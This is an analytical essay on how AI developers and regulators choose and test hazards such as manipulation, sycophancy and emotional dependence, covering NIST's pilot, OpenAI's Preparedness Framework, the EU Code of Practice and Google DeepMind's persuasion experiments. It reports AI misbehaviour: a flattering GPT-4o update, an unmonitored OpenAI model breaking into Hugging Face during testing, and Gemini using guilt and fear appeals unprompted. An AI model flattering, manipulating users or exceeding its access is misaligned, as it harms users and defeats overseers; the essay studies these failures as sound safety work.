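The scripted test gave the most reassuring result for the travel planner and the television guide, but the most alarming one for the meal planner. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users missed faults that the trained annotators noticed, the model handled scripted single prompts badly, or the script did not resemble real use. If users missed the faults, the field test was too lenient, and if the script was unrealistic, the scripted test was too harsh. The pilot cannot distinguish between these explanations.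 It was also small, with scores based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. The meal planner's script consisted of eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.

The television guide's high field score reflects users who found the guide unhelpful, and hardly reflects the hazard that spoilers stood in for. On the risk scale, testers' answers to five questions came to 5.00 for unhelpfulness, 5.00 for incompleteness, 5.00 for dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for spoilers. (The complaints may still be relevant, because withholding permitted information also counts as a failure in this scenario.) NIST took the median of the five, 5.00, and averaged it with the annotators' 3.58 to get 4.29. With the mean, which NIST used for the red teamers' answers, the users' figure would be 3.33 and the field score 3.46, slightly below the red-teaming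 score of 3.55. The choice of average therefore determined which level of testing found the most risk. A median is also a questionable choice for safety work, because it usually won't change if one tester in ten receives a recipe containing an allergen.

The annotators had difficulty too. In 111 of 964 risk assessments, they could not tell whether an application had broken its rules. If trained people can be unsure about a recipe or a plot twist, they will probably find manipulation much harder to judge.

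The pilot could find some hazards that nobody had listed, because its questionnaire asked red teamers whether they had produced harmful outcomes outside the assigned scenario. But its applications could adapt to a user only within a single session, and the plan left long-term modeling of users to future evaluations. All three levels would therefore have missed a dependence that develops over weeks.

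The 2024 plan called for a much larger evaluation after the pilot, but NIST appears not to have published results from one. In August 2026 NIST released a draft of a more general method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for organizations that want to design their own assessments, and in September it listed a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. These documents make the approach easier for others to copy, but they do not oblige anyone to use it. The results of a related red-teaming exercise in October 2024 remained unpublished, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*).

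### Objections to the framework

Weidinger and colleagues accept that researchers can measure societal harm directly only after deployment, but a company must decide beforehand whether to release the model. Before deployment, researchers can use forecasts, comparisons with older technologies and small pilots, all of which have serious weaknesses. A labor forecast may show that a model can do half of a translator's tasks, but not whether the translator will earn more or lose her job. A pilot in one firm can mislead because the effects may change once every firm has the same tool.

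However, listing a hazard is much easier than measuring it. A forecast too vague to yield a probability can still justify listing job losses and choosing in advance which statistics to watch. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) similarly advises developers not to ignore identified risks just because they would be hard to measure. The objection is weaker still for human interaction, because evaluators can run field tests in a controlled setting before deployment, as *Reality Check* (2025) points out.

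Causes are hard to separate even after release. If trust in the news falls in the year a chatbot launches, the cause might be the chatbot, an election or a scandal at a broadcaster. Researchers can sometimes separate these causes by comparing places. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2023) compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to ChatGPT. Such a comparison rules out anything that affected all the places equally. But as chatbots reach nearly everyone, places without them become harder to find. Randomized experiments isolate causes better, but they usually miss small effects. Weidinger and colleagues sensibly recommend combining methods, but several weak pieces of evidence can share the same flaw.

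Studies with people are expensive because they need participants, ethical review and staff who can design experiments. Weidinger and colleagues say some of this expertise may be rare in organizations that develop AI. For the largest developers, the delay is probably a bigger obstacle than the money, since an automated test can run overnight and a study of dependence might take months. Weidinger and colleagues propose running cheap tests often, adding slower ones, and sharing the work among developers, application companies and public bodies. But when the work is shared, each party can easily assume that another is doing it. Sharing also leaves the systemic layer largely to institutions like NIST, whose pilot had no full-time staff.

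The most serious difficulty is that a developer can test at every layer and still not look for the right hazard. In April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test, a method that belongs to the human interaction layer, but used it to find out which model people preferred. Weidinger and colleagues had observed in 2023 that companies historically used such testing to develop products rather than to assess risks. The layers help a developer decide where to look, but it also needs a harm taxonomy to decide which hazards to look for.

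The team's own taxonomy would have only partly helped OpenAI. Its detailed version has 21 entries, including one for overreliance, which covers people who become emotionally dependent on a model, but none for sycophancy. A developer working through the list might have tested for dependence and noticed the flattery while doing so. A taxonomy made by merging older ones can also miss whatever they all left out.

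Testers also have to adapt general categories to the setting before they can test for them. Kennedy and colleagues cite the criticism that popular taxonomies are too general to use directly because norms differ between settings. A tester checking for toxic content in Singapore, for example, has to know what counts as an insult there. Adding more categories will not replace people with that local knowledge.

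Weidinger and colleagues partly address the problem of missing entries. Their framework includes exploratory work, such as open-ended probing and interviews, whose findings can lead to a proper test. They don't claim completeness, and they write that choosing what to evaluate is always partly a judgment about which harms are important. A company with 21 entries to consider before a release date has to make that judgment, and the rule it uses can exclude a hazard before anyone has tested for it.

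## Which hazards get on the list: OpenAI's framework and the EU Code of Practice

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published a new rule for choosing hazards, nine days before it began releasing the flattering GPT-4o update. The rule took persuasion off the list of capabilities that can hold back a release. In July the European Union published a code of practice that requires every developer that signs it to assess its most advanced models for harmful manipulation. Both rules deal with severe risks and leave developers considerable judgment, but they treat weak evidence and slow harm very differently.

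### What OpenAI tracked in 2023

OpenAI's rule is part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier safety framework. The first version (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy, such as a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each category had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below in every category with its safeguards in place, so a model's persuasion score alone could block its release.

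The persuasion levels compared a model with human persuaders. A model rated low was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and one rated medium matched an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with an ordinary person. A model rated high was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI's main worry was that a model could supply strong persuasion, which usually takes a lot of human effort, at almost no cost.

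The upper levels would have been very hard to test, because researchers can compare a chatbot with a newspaper article in an experiment but can't recruit a comparison group of country-wide change agents. A political scientist might have suggested a threshold in percentage points of opinion change and a minimum duration for that change. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

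OpenAI also wrote that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It asked its Preparedness team to look for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The team would follow new research, watch for misuse of OpenAI's products, and argue for new categories in its reports to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of staff from across the company. OpenAI's leaders made the final decision.

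This was a strength, because somebody was responsible for what the list left out. But people who watch for misuse will mostly find users with bad intentions, and flattery and dependence can arise without them. OpenAI wanted "a sufficient diversity of perspectives" in the advisory group but didn't say which disciplines that meant.

The 2025 version has no section on unknown unknowns. Instead, OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. OpenAI also reviews its categories periodically. It may be searching as widely as before, but its published commitment is vaguer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the disbanding of OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2026, but that OpenAI says the team still exists.

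### Five criteria and three hazards

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the framework's threshold, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
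- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It wrote that persuasion does not fit the criteria but did not say which ones persuasion fails, so the verdicts below are an interpretation.

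| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Mass political persuasion | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Met: a novice follows the model's advice and releases a known pathogen | Arguable: a campaign swings an election and the winner starts a war | Arguable: some dependent users die, but thousands of deaths would have to come from separate cases |
| Measurable | Met: tests cover each stage from planning to release | Doubtful: experiments measure opinions, which track severe harm only loosely | Doubtful: dependence also reflects the user and the length of use |
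| Severe | Met | Fails unless later consequences count | Fails unless separate cases count together |
| Net new | Met for novices | Probably met: propaganda is old, but not at this price | Doubtful: companion apps existed by 2021, with fewer users |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Met: nobody can undo the deaths | Usually fails: people can change their minds and vote again | Fails: it usually builds over weeks, and the company can change the product |

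Even the biological weapon fits less neatly than the table suggests. OpenAI's tests at the time covered five stages of making one, with questions such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory process. A model could answer all of these correctly and still fail to help a clumsy novice do the work. If such an indirect test is good enough, it seems odd to reject persuasion as unmeasurable, since an experiment can record people changing their minds. The case for listing persuasion is weaker at the next step, from changed minds to thousands of deaths.

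That makes severity the most obvious criterion for persuasion to fail, because a changed vote doesn't injure anyone by itself. But OpenAI counts indirect harm elsewhere. It tracks AI self-improvement, which doesn't injure anyone by itself either, because rapid progress could outpace the company's ability to notice and control other dangers. In 2023 OpenAI described critical-level persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Such a weapon could surely cause severe harm, so to justify leaving persuasion off the list, OpenAI has to argue that persuasion this powerful is unlikely or that there would be time to respond.

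Emotional dependence meets nearly every criterion less well than persuasion does. It is also hard to treat as a capability. A test can establish that a model is able to design a virus, and the danger grows with that ability. Emotional dependence doesn't stem from a comparable ability, and a fairly weak model with a warm manner and a good memory might attract more dependent users than a more capable one.

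### Slow harm and the fifth criterion

A harm that is slow and spread out can meet the criteria if nobody can reverse it. The severity threshold doesn't require a single event.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, and that a chatbot with 800 million users raises the rate among them to 11. The chatbot would cause 8,000 extra deaths a year, which would meet the severity threshold if separate deaths are counted together. This harm would still fail the fifth criterion, because the deaths would be spread over the year and the company could prevent most of the later ones by fixing the model.

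The fifth criterion works well for obvious harms but much less well for those that only statistical analysis could detect, because the company can only fix a problem it knows about. In this example, 88,000 users would die by suicide instead of 80,000, spread over so many countries that no hospital or newspaper would see anything unusual. OpenAI would have to measure the effect to notice it, but the framework doesn't require that measurement because the problem could be remedied.

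One reasonable defense of the rule is that a company could not undo an engineered epidemic, whereas OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. A short list might also allow better tests of the hazards on it. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks, and called the evaluations a mixed bag.

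The change probably didn't cause the failure of April 2025. The old levels measured how well a model changes people's minds, and flattery mostly confirms what people already think. The new version covers an update only if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold, which a change in personality would not do. Under either version, detecting the flattery was left to OpenAI's other tests, none of which tracked it.

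### What OpenAI relies on instead

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it would handle persuasion through other policies, including the Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work with C2PA, a group that sets standards for labeling where digital content came from, and to its support for state laws on the same subject.

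These measures suit organized propaganda fairly well, because a covert campaign leaves patterns across many accounts that an investigator can find and a laboratory test cannot. They are much less useful for private conversation. Labeling does little for someone who already knows they are talking to ChatGPT, and a ban on political campaigning doesn't cover a model that encourages a user to quit his medication. None of the measures produces a score that could stop a launch, as a "high" rating for persuasion could have done before.

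OpenAI could have made persuasion a *research category* instead of removing it. The 2025 version introduced these categories for capabilities that fail the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI commits to developing threat models (accounts of how the harm could happen) and better tests for these capabilities. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in this group, partly because nobody can fully study them outside classified settings. Because this option existed, failing the criteria cannot fully explain why OpenAI removed persuasion. OpenAI must also have judged either that persuasion was unlikely to contribute to severe harm or that other teams were better placed to deal with it.

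OpenAI kept parts of the old persuasion category. In 2023, that category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access). The 2025 research categories cover deception when a model deceives the people overseeing it, and social engineering when a model manipulates someone as a step in, for example, a cyberattack. The main part OpenAI dropped was a model's influence on the beliefs of ordinary users and voters.

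Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote in the headline of their news article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that OpenAI no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI makes a narrower claim, that persuasion falls outside its definition of severe harm and its criteria for tracking. It could still believe that persuasion does a great deal of damage.

### OpenAI's lists in 2026

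OpenAI put manipulation back on a list of hazards in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code. It has four categories: cyber offense, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

OpenAI's entry for manipulation is much less detailed than its entries for cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control. Each of those has three tiers of risk with examples, and OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Manipulation has no tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says it is at an early stage. The company expects monitoring after release to work better than testing models beforehand. That is plausible for influence operations, the main example in its definition of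 manipulation, but it leaves the hazard on the list without a test that could delay a release.

The new document has a much lower threshold for harm. Its definition of systemic risk includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but with the unhelpful condition that they arise "from a single incident". The 8,000 deaths in the invented example would come from thousands of incidents, so they would not meet this part of the definition. OpenAI could still include them, because the definition covers severe harm more broadly and gives this as one case. OpenAI says it "may" ask outside experts for input and does not specify their fields beyond "relevant domains".

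OpenAI also plans to change the Preparedness Framework, but its published reasons concern cyber capabilities, not persuasion. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated its capabilities. Around the same time, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The changes planned in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security.

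The breach shows that engineers' hazard lists can fail on technical questions as well as social ones. Cybersecurity had been on OpenAI's list since 2023, and the company still misjudged a model's abilities. But because it already had a category, a threshold and evaluations, OpenAI had a procedure to follow once the evidence changed. It paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and tightened its safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the critical level, still citing the framework of April 2025.

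### Manipulation in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way of meeting them. By August 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed it, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that signatories to the Code must always assess four risks. OpenAI later adopted the same four. A developer can't remove manipulation from this list by arguing that the evidence is weak or the harm reversible. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. It is aimed at large populations or high-stakes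 decision-makers.

This is broader than Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation in that it includes persuasion that leaves a person's reasoning intact. It is also narrower, because the word "strategic" suggests a plan, and the sycophantic GPT-4o had no plan for its users. A developer could assess election interference thoroughly under this heading and never test for flattery.

The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2025) welcomed the mention of manipulation but called the wording too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation. If developers don't know whether to look for fake candidates, discouraged voters or slanted answers about party programs, they can satisfy the requirement by testing for whichever is easiest.

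Article 5 of the AI Act also directly bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability with similar harm. Significant harm to one person is enough, so the ban can cover cases far too small for the Code. Article 5 does not tell developers how to search for hazards, but it gives companies that fear breaking the law some reason to search.

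### Finding risks beyond the four

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) leaves its list of systemic risks open, so signatories can add sociotechnical hazards. They commit to identifying systemic risks through a structured process and writing scenarios for each one. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on AI policy, explains that signatories compile the list from broad types of risk, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Emotional dependence could go on the list as a risk to public health.

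In METR's template for this process, the developer first lists possible risks, drawing on outside research, monitoring of its released models, reports of serious incidents, and information from regulators and research institutes. METR's examples include the concentration of power and risks to freedom of expression and economic security. The developer then selects risks for full analysis according to whether they stem from the model's advanced capabilities, how much they could affect society, how fast they develop and how easily people can remedy them. It also considers the setting, including the number of users. Finally, it publishes the risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one.

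OpenAI's fifth criterion also covers how fast a harm occurs and whether it can be remedied, but it excludes any risk that is both slow and fixable. METR's template treats speed and remedy as factors to weigh against others, so a slow harm that reaches 800 million people could still qualify. The reasons for excluding a risk would also be public, which matters because Stelling and colleagues found that most companies did not explain why they had left risks out.

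The Code and OpenAI's criteria also differ on how to treat weak evidence. Under OpenAI's rule, a hazard that nobody can measure does not become a tracked category. A recital, or introductory statement of principle, in the Code stresses precaution for risks where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). These principles lead to opposite decisions on manipulation and dependence, where measurement is the main difficulty.

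Emotional dependence could still fail to qualify as a systemic risk under the Code. In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs who led the drafting write that systemic risk under the AI Act is centrally about capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. People became attached to Replika when it ran on technology far weaker than today's, so a developer could argue that dependence isn't specific to frontier models and leave it out. Others could argue that better memory and more convincing conversation make dependence more likely. Settling this would require comparing users of stronger and weaker models over months.

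The Code is also about models rather than the products built on them. Developers should consider surrounding software as far as they can reasonably foresee it, but many of the features that could make a chatbot hard to stop using, such as notifications or a persistent character, are product decisions.

### Expertise, tests and enforcement

The Code's appendix on model evaluations requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing. For manipulation, that knowledge is largely psychology and political science. The appendix also requires qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions. A recital recognizes the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives" of civil society and academia in understanding a model's effects. This comes closer to NOPSEMA's advice to include the people exposed to a hazard than anything in OpenAI's two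 frameworks.

Most of the provisions on expertise apply after a hazard is on the list. A psychologist on the team that tests for manipulation can improve those tests, but may have no part in the earlier decision about whether to test for dependence.

Even with the right people, tests for manipulation have proved hard to specify. METR's template includes a sample threshold for cyberattacks, under which a model should count as dangerous if it can solve, half of the time, problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. For biological and chemical weapons, the template refers to attacks that kill more than 100 people. For harmful manipulation, it has a placeholder noting that a measurable tier should go there. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed companies' scenarios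 for manipulation at its third meeting. This difficulty makes OpenAI's empty entry of May 2026 look less like evasion, although OpenAI had given up its own levels for persuasion a year earlier.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties apply to breaches of the Act, so a company that departs from the Code has not necessarily broken the law. Following the Code is also not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

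The Commission must then judge whether an exploratory approach to manipulation is good enough. Unlike OpenAI's testers in April 2025, it can act against a company that wants to go ahead with a release. But it will have to decide what counts as a competent assessment of manipulation, and there is no agreed standard for that.

### Other developers' lists

A few companies had put hazards of this kind on their lists before the Commission's powers took effect. NVIDIA, which mainly makes AI chips, lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside persuasion and manipulation. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, includes harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, such as a biased output that leads to an illegal decision. OpenAI's safety tests of April 2025 largely lacked this category.

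Commercial incentives may explain some of the difference. A bank that rejects loan applicants on the advice of a biased model can be sued, so it will want assurances about discrimination from the company that sold it the model. A lonely person who spends six hours a day with a chatbot is also a paying customer but may have no complaints.

Listing a hazard commits a company to very little until someone designs a test for it. Google DeepMind has set a capability threshold for manipulation and run experiments on it with thousands of people.

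## Google DeepMind's tests for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind's work on manipulation started from an old philosophical question about what separates manipulation from persuasion. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) gave an answer that engineers could turn into tests. Most of them worked at Google, and several came from universities. About a year and a half later, the company added manipulation to its list of severe risks and used the paper's distinctions to design its tests.

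### Two kinds of persuasion, two kinds of harm

*Rational persuasion* gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses their reasoning, and it doesn't have to involve a lie. A charity collector can play on someone's guilt without telling her anything false. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations mix the two. A fitness coach may cite good medical evidence for exercise and also shame a client about his body.

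They also distinguish two kinds of harm. A *process harm* is damage to a person's ability to decide for herself, and manipulation causes it even when she makes a good choice. An *outcome harm* comes from what she then believes or does. Rational persuasion can cause only outcome harm, for example if an AI uses good arguments to talk someone into a healthier diet and he develops an eating disorder.

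The distinction matters for testing because outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Manipulative tactics are easier to spot because they appear in the transcript. El-Sayed and colleagues recommended focusing on process for this reason, and because people agree more about manipulation being wrong than about which outcomes are bad. They expected that less manipulation would usually mean fewer bad outcomes, but later experiments only partly supported this.

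Their list of persuasive mechanisms has six groups: building trust, seeming human, personalizing messages, deceiving, using manipulative strategies such as threats, and changing how choices are presented. They compiled it from a literature review and workshops with academics in fields including philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics, and they didn't claim it was complete. The trust group includes flattery and sycophancy. Researchers drawing on social science had therefore listed this hazard a year before OpenAI's release tests missed it in the GPT-4o update.

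### The manipulation threshold

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a *critical capability level*, its term for a capability that could create a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" among the people who talk to it, in situations the company has identified as high-stakes. These changes must also be reasonably likely to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition doesn't specify how many people must change their minds, by how much or for how long.

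The company also sets an *alert threshold* below each critical level. When a model crosses it, staff examine how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level, the company can release it only after an internal body approves a *safety case*, an argument that safeguards such as monitoring and account suspensions have made the risk acceptable. In judging the risk, the company may consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, each could use the others' models to justify releasing its own.

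The framework also recommends a level of security to protect such a model from theft. Google DeepMind argued against very costly security on the grounds that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI's fifth criterion excludes a hazard from tracking for rather similar reasons. Google DeepMind used these reasons only to limit the cost of security, so it still has to test for manipulation.

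In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its recommended security for harmful manipulation to the level it recommends for biological weapons and cyberattacks. It kept the wording of the manipulation threshold and still called it exploratory. The same revision introduced lower capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe, though none for manipulation. The framework classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, which means that somebody deliberately exploits the model, so the category excludes a chatbot that flatters its users because of a training mistake.

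### The experiment

Akbulut and colleagues published the full version of the company's test in March 2026. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies covering public policy, finance and health. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Weidinger, who had called for more studies of human interaction in her three-layer framework, was a coauthor.

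The team measured propensity and efficacy separately. *Propensity* is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, a proxy for process harm. *Efficacy* is how much talking to the model changes people's beliefs or actions, a proxy for outcome harm.

The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of roughly equal size:

- **Told to manipulate:** the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
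- **Hidden goal only:** the model had a goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Cards:** participants read one-sided arguments on cards and did not talk to an AI.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Everyone then rated their belief again and had two chances to act on it, one of which cost money. The amounts below are for American participants.

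| Subject | What people judged | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a $3 bonus to a nonprofit |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe and a risky fund | Ask to see a financial adviser | Invest a $1 bonus in the chosen split |
| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

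Behavioral measures are a useful check on the ratings, because people can move a slider to please a researcher without giving anything up. But the team had invented the nonprofits, funds and supplements, so the experiment required deceiving participants. An ethics committee within Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. At the end, participants watched a video explaining the study and took a compulsory quiz to show they had understood it.

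### Reading an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the number of people it happens to divided by the number it doesn't happen to. Suppose that 20 of 100 people who read the cards switch sides on a policy, and 40 of 100 people who talk to the model do. The odds are 20/80 = 0.25 for the cards and 40/60 = 0.67 for the model, so the odds ratio is 0.67/0.25, or about 2.7. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the model and the cards worked equally well.

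In this example, people who talked to the model were twice as likely to switch, not 2.7 times as likely. The ratio also depends on how persuasive the cards are. If they had persuaded 40 of 100 readers, the ratio would fall to 1, even though the model would have changed just as many minds.

### Effects on belief and behavior

The researchers separated participants who moved further in the direction they already leaned from those who switched sides. The table shows the statistically significant differences.

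| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Both AI groups above cards | Told to manipulate highest, then hidden goal, then cards | Hidden goal below cards |
| Belief switched | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards | Told to manipulate above both other groups |
| Action without money | Both AI groups above cards | None | None |
| Action with money | None | Both AI groups above cards | None |

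The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety guardrails may have made the model less engaging on health, where participants found it less helpful and more repetitive than on other subjects. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group. The result on money in the finance study may have arisen because participants could hope to double the bonus they invested, whereas in the policy and health studies they had to give money up.

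A team that tested only financial advice would have found the model much more influential than one that tested only health advice. Automated tests have the same problem if they cover one subject or average over many. General-purpose chatbots discuss all of these subjects, so choosing scenarios is part of identifying hazards.

Telling the model to manipulate made little difference to most outcomes. On policy, for example, the model changed more minds than the cards did whether or not it was told to manipulate, and the difference between the two conditions was not significant. This makes it hard to attribute the changes to manipulation, because people may have responded to good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. The study is therefore much better evidence that Gemini can influence people than that it can do so by undermining their reasoning.

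### Counting manipulative cues

To measure propensity, the team looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They took these from the 2024 taxonomy after asking independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics which posed the greatest threat to people's ability to deliberate. The list does not include flattery or sycophancy, so a model as sycophantic as the GPT-4o of April 2025 could score very low on propensity.

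Another language model counted the cues, which makes this part of the test easy to repeat. The team counted cues only in conversations about policy, because it had checked that model's judgments against human annotations only for those conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of responses when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it was given only a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning others and appeals to guilt.

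The 8.8 percent rate is troubling because nobody had asked the model to manipulate. If each response independently had an 8.8 percent chance of containing a cue, 37 percent of conversations with five responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵ = 0.37). The true share is probably lower, since cues are likely to cluster in certain conversations. The model was also arguing for an assigned side, so these figures do not measure how often it manipulates people who ask an ordinary question.

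When told to manipulate, the model used manipulative cues in more than three times as many responses, but it usually didn't change significantly more minds. Belief change was more common in conversations where the model maligned others or made people doubt their surroundings, and less common where it appealed to fear or guilt.

These are correlations, and causation could run the other way. If the model appeals to guilt when someone resists its arguments, such appeals will be common in failed conversations even if they didn't cause the failure. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning the cues a model uses. The team also examined many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some could be chance findings.

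### India, Britain and America

Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. On health and policy, Indian participants' beliefs strengthened less but they were more willing to act, which a test of beliefs alone would not have shown.

The comparisons pooled the experimental groups, so they show that people in the three countries behaved differently, but not that the chatbot's advantage over the cards differed. Indian participants might, for example, be more willing to sign petitions with or without the chatbot. Even so, a developer that tests only in Britain or America has little basis for assuming its results apply in India. An automated benchmark has the same limitation unless someone has checked its simulated users against real people in each country.

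### Simulated people

Automated benchmarks for manipulation usually count attempts or have a second model play the user. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, mostly with the help of an AI model, and tested 13 models on each in four-turn conversations. GPT-4o also scored each conversation for 15 manipulation strategies. A separate index measured how well the simulated user resisted.

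Manipulation appeared to work very well in this benchmark. The correlation between a model's manipulation score and the user's resistance was about −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Emotional blackmail was the strategy most strongly correlated with lower resistance, at −0.81. But among the real people in Google DeepMind's study, the related tactics of guilt and fear were associated with less change.

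Part of the contrast may come from the methods. Yue and colleagues averaged over many conversations, which usually makes correlations look stronger, and their categories differ from Google DeepMind's. But GPT-4o, when playing a person, may also give in to emotional pressure more readily than real people do. Akbulut and colleagues' own simulated conversations produced more manipulative cues than the real conversations did.

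A team that relied on simulations alone might therefore focus on suppressing appeals to guilt and fear, and pay less attention to the tactics that correlated with success in real conversations. It could also misjudge whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. A rise in manipulative cues is a reason to investigate, but does not show that the model changes more minds.

Automated tests are still worth running, because an attempt at manipulation can be a safety failure even if it persuades no one, as when a chatbot tries to recruit someone for a terrorist group. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* uses a benchmark called APE to track such attempts. It reports that in August 2025 four leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted persuasion on controversial and conspiratorial topics almost every time.

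CogManip also covers sycophancy and dependency, which Google DeepMind's eight cues omit. It takes few enough resources to compare many models, whereas repeating the nine studies for 13 models would take about 130,000 participants. Weidinger and colleagues advise frequent use of tests that need few resources. That advice suits CogManip well, because its results can help a developer decide which models and behaviors to test with people.

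### Small stakes and short conversations

Participants in the experiments could lose little more than a few dollars. The researchers could not ethically cause serious harm, so they measured small changes and treated them as a sign of larger risks. But someone who gives up part of a $3 bonus after a chat may still refuse to hand over her savings. The framework's threshold concerns harm at a severe scale, and the experiments provide no way to estimate that risk from the small changes they measured.

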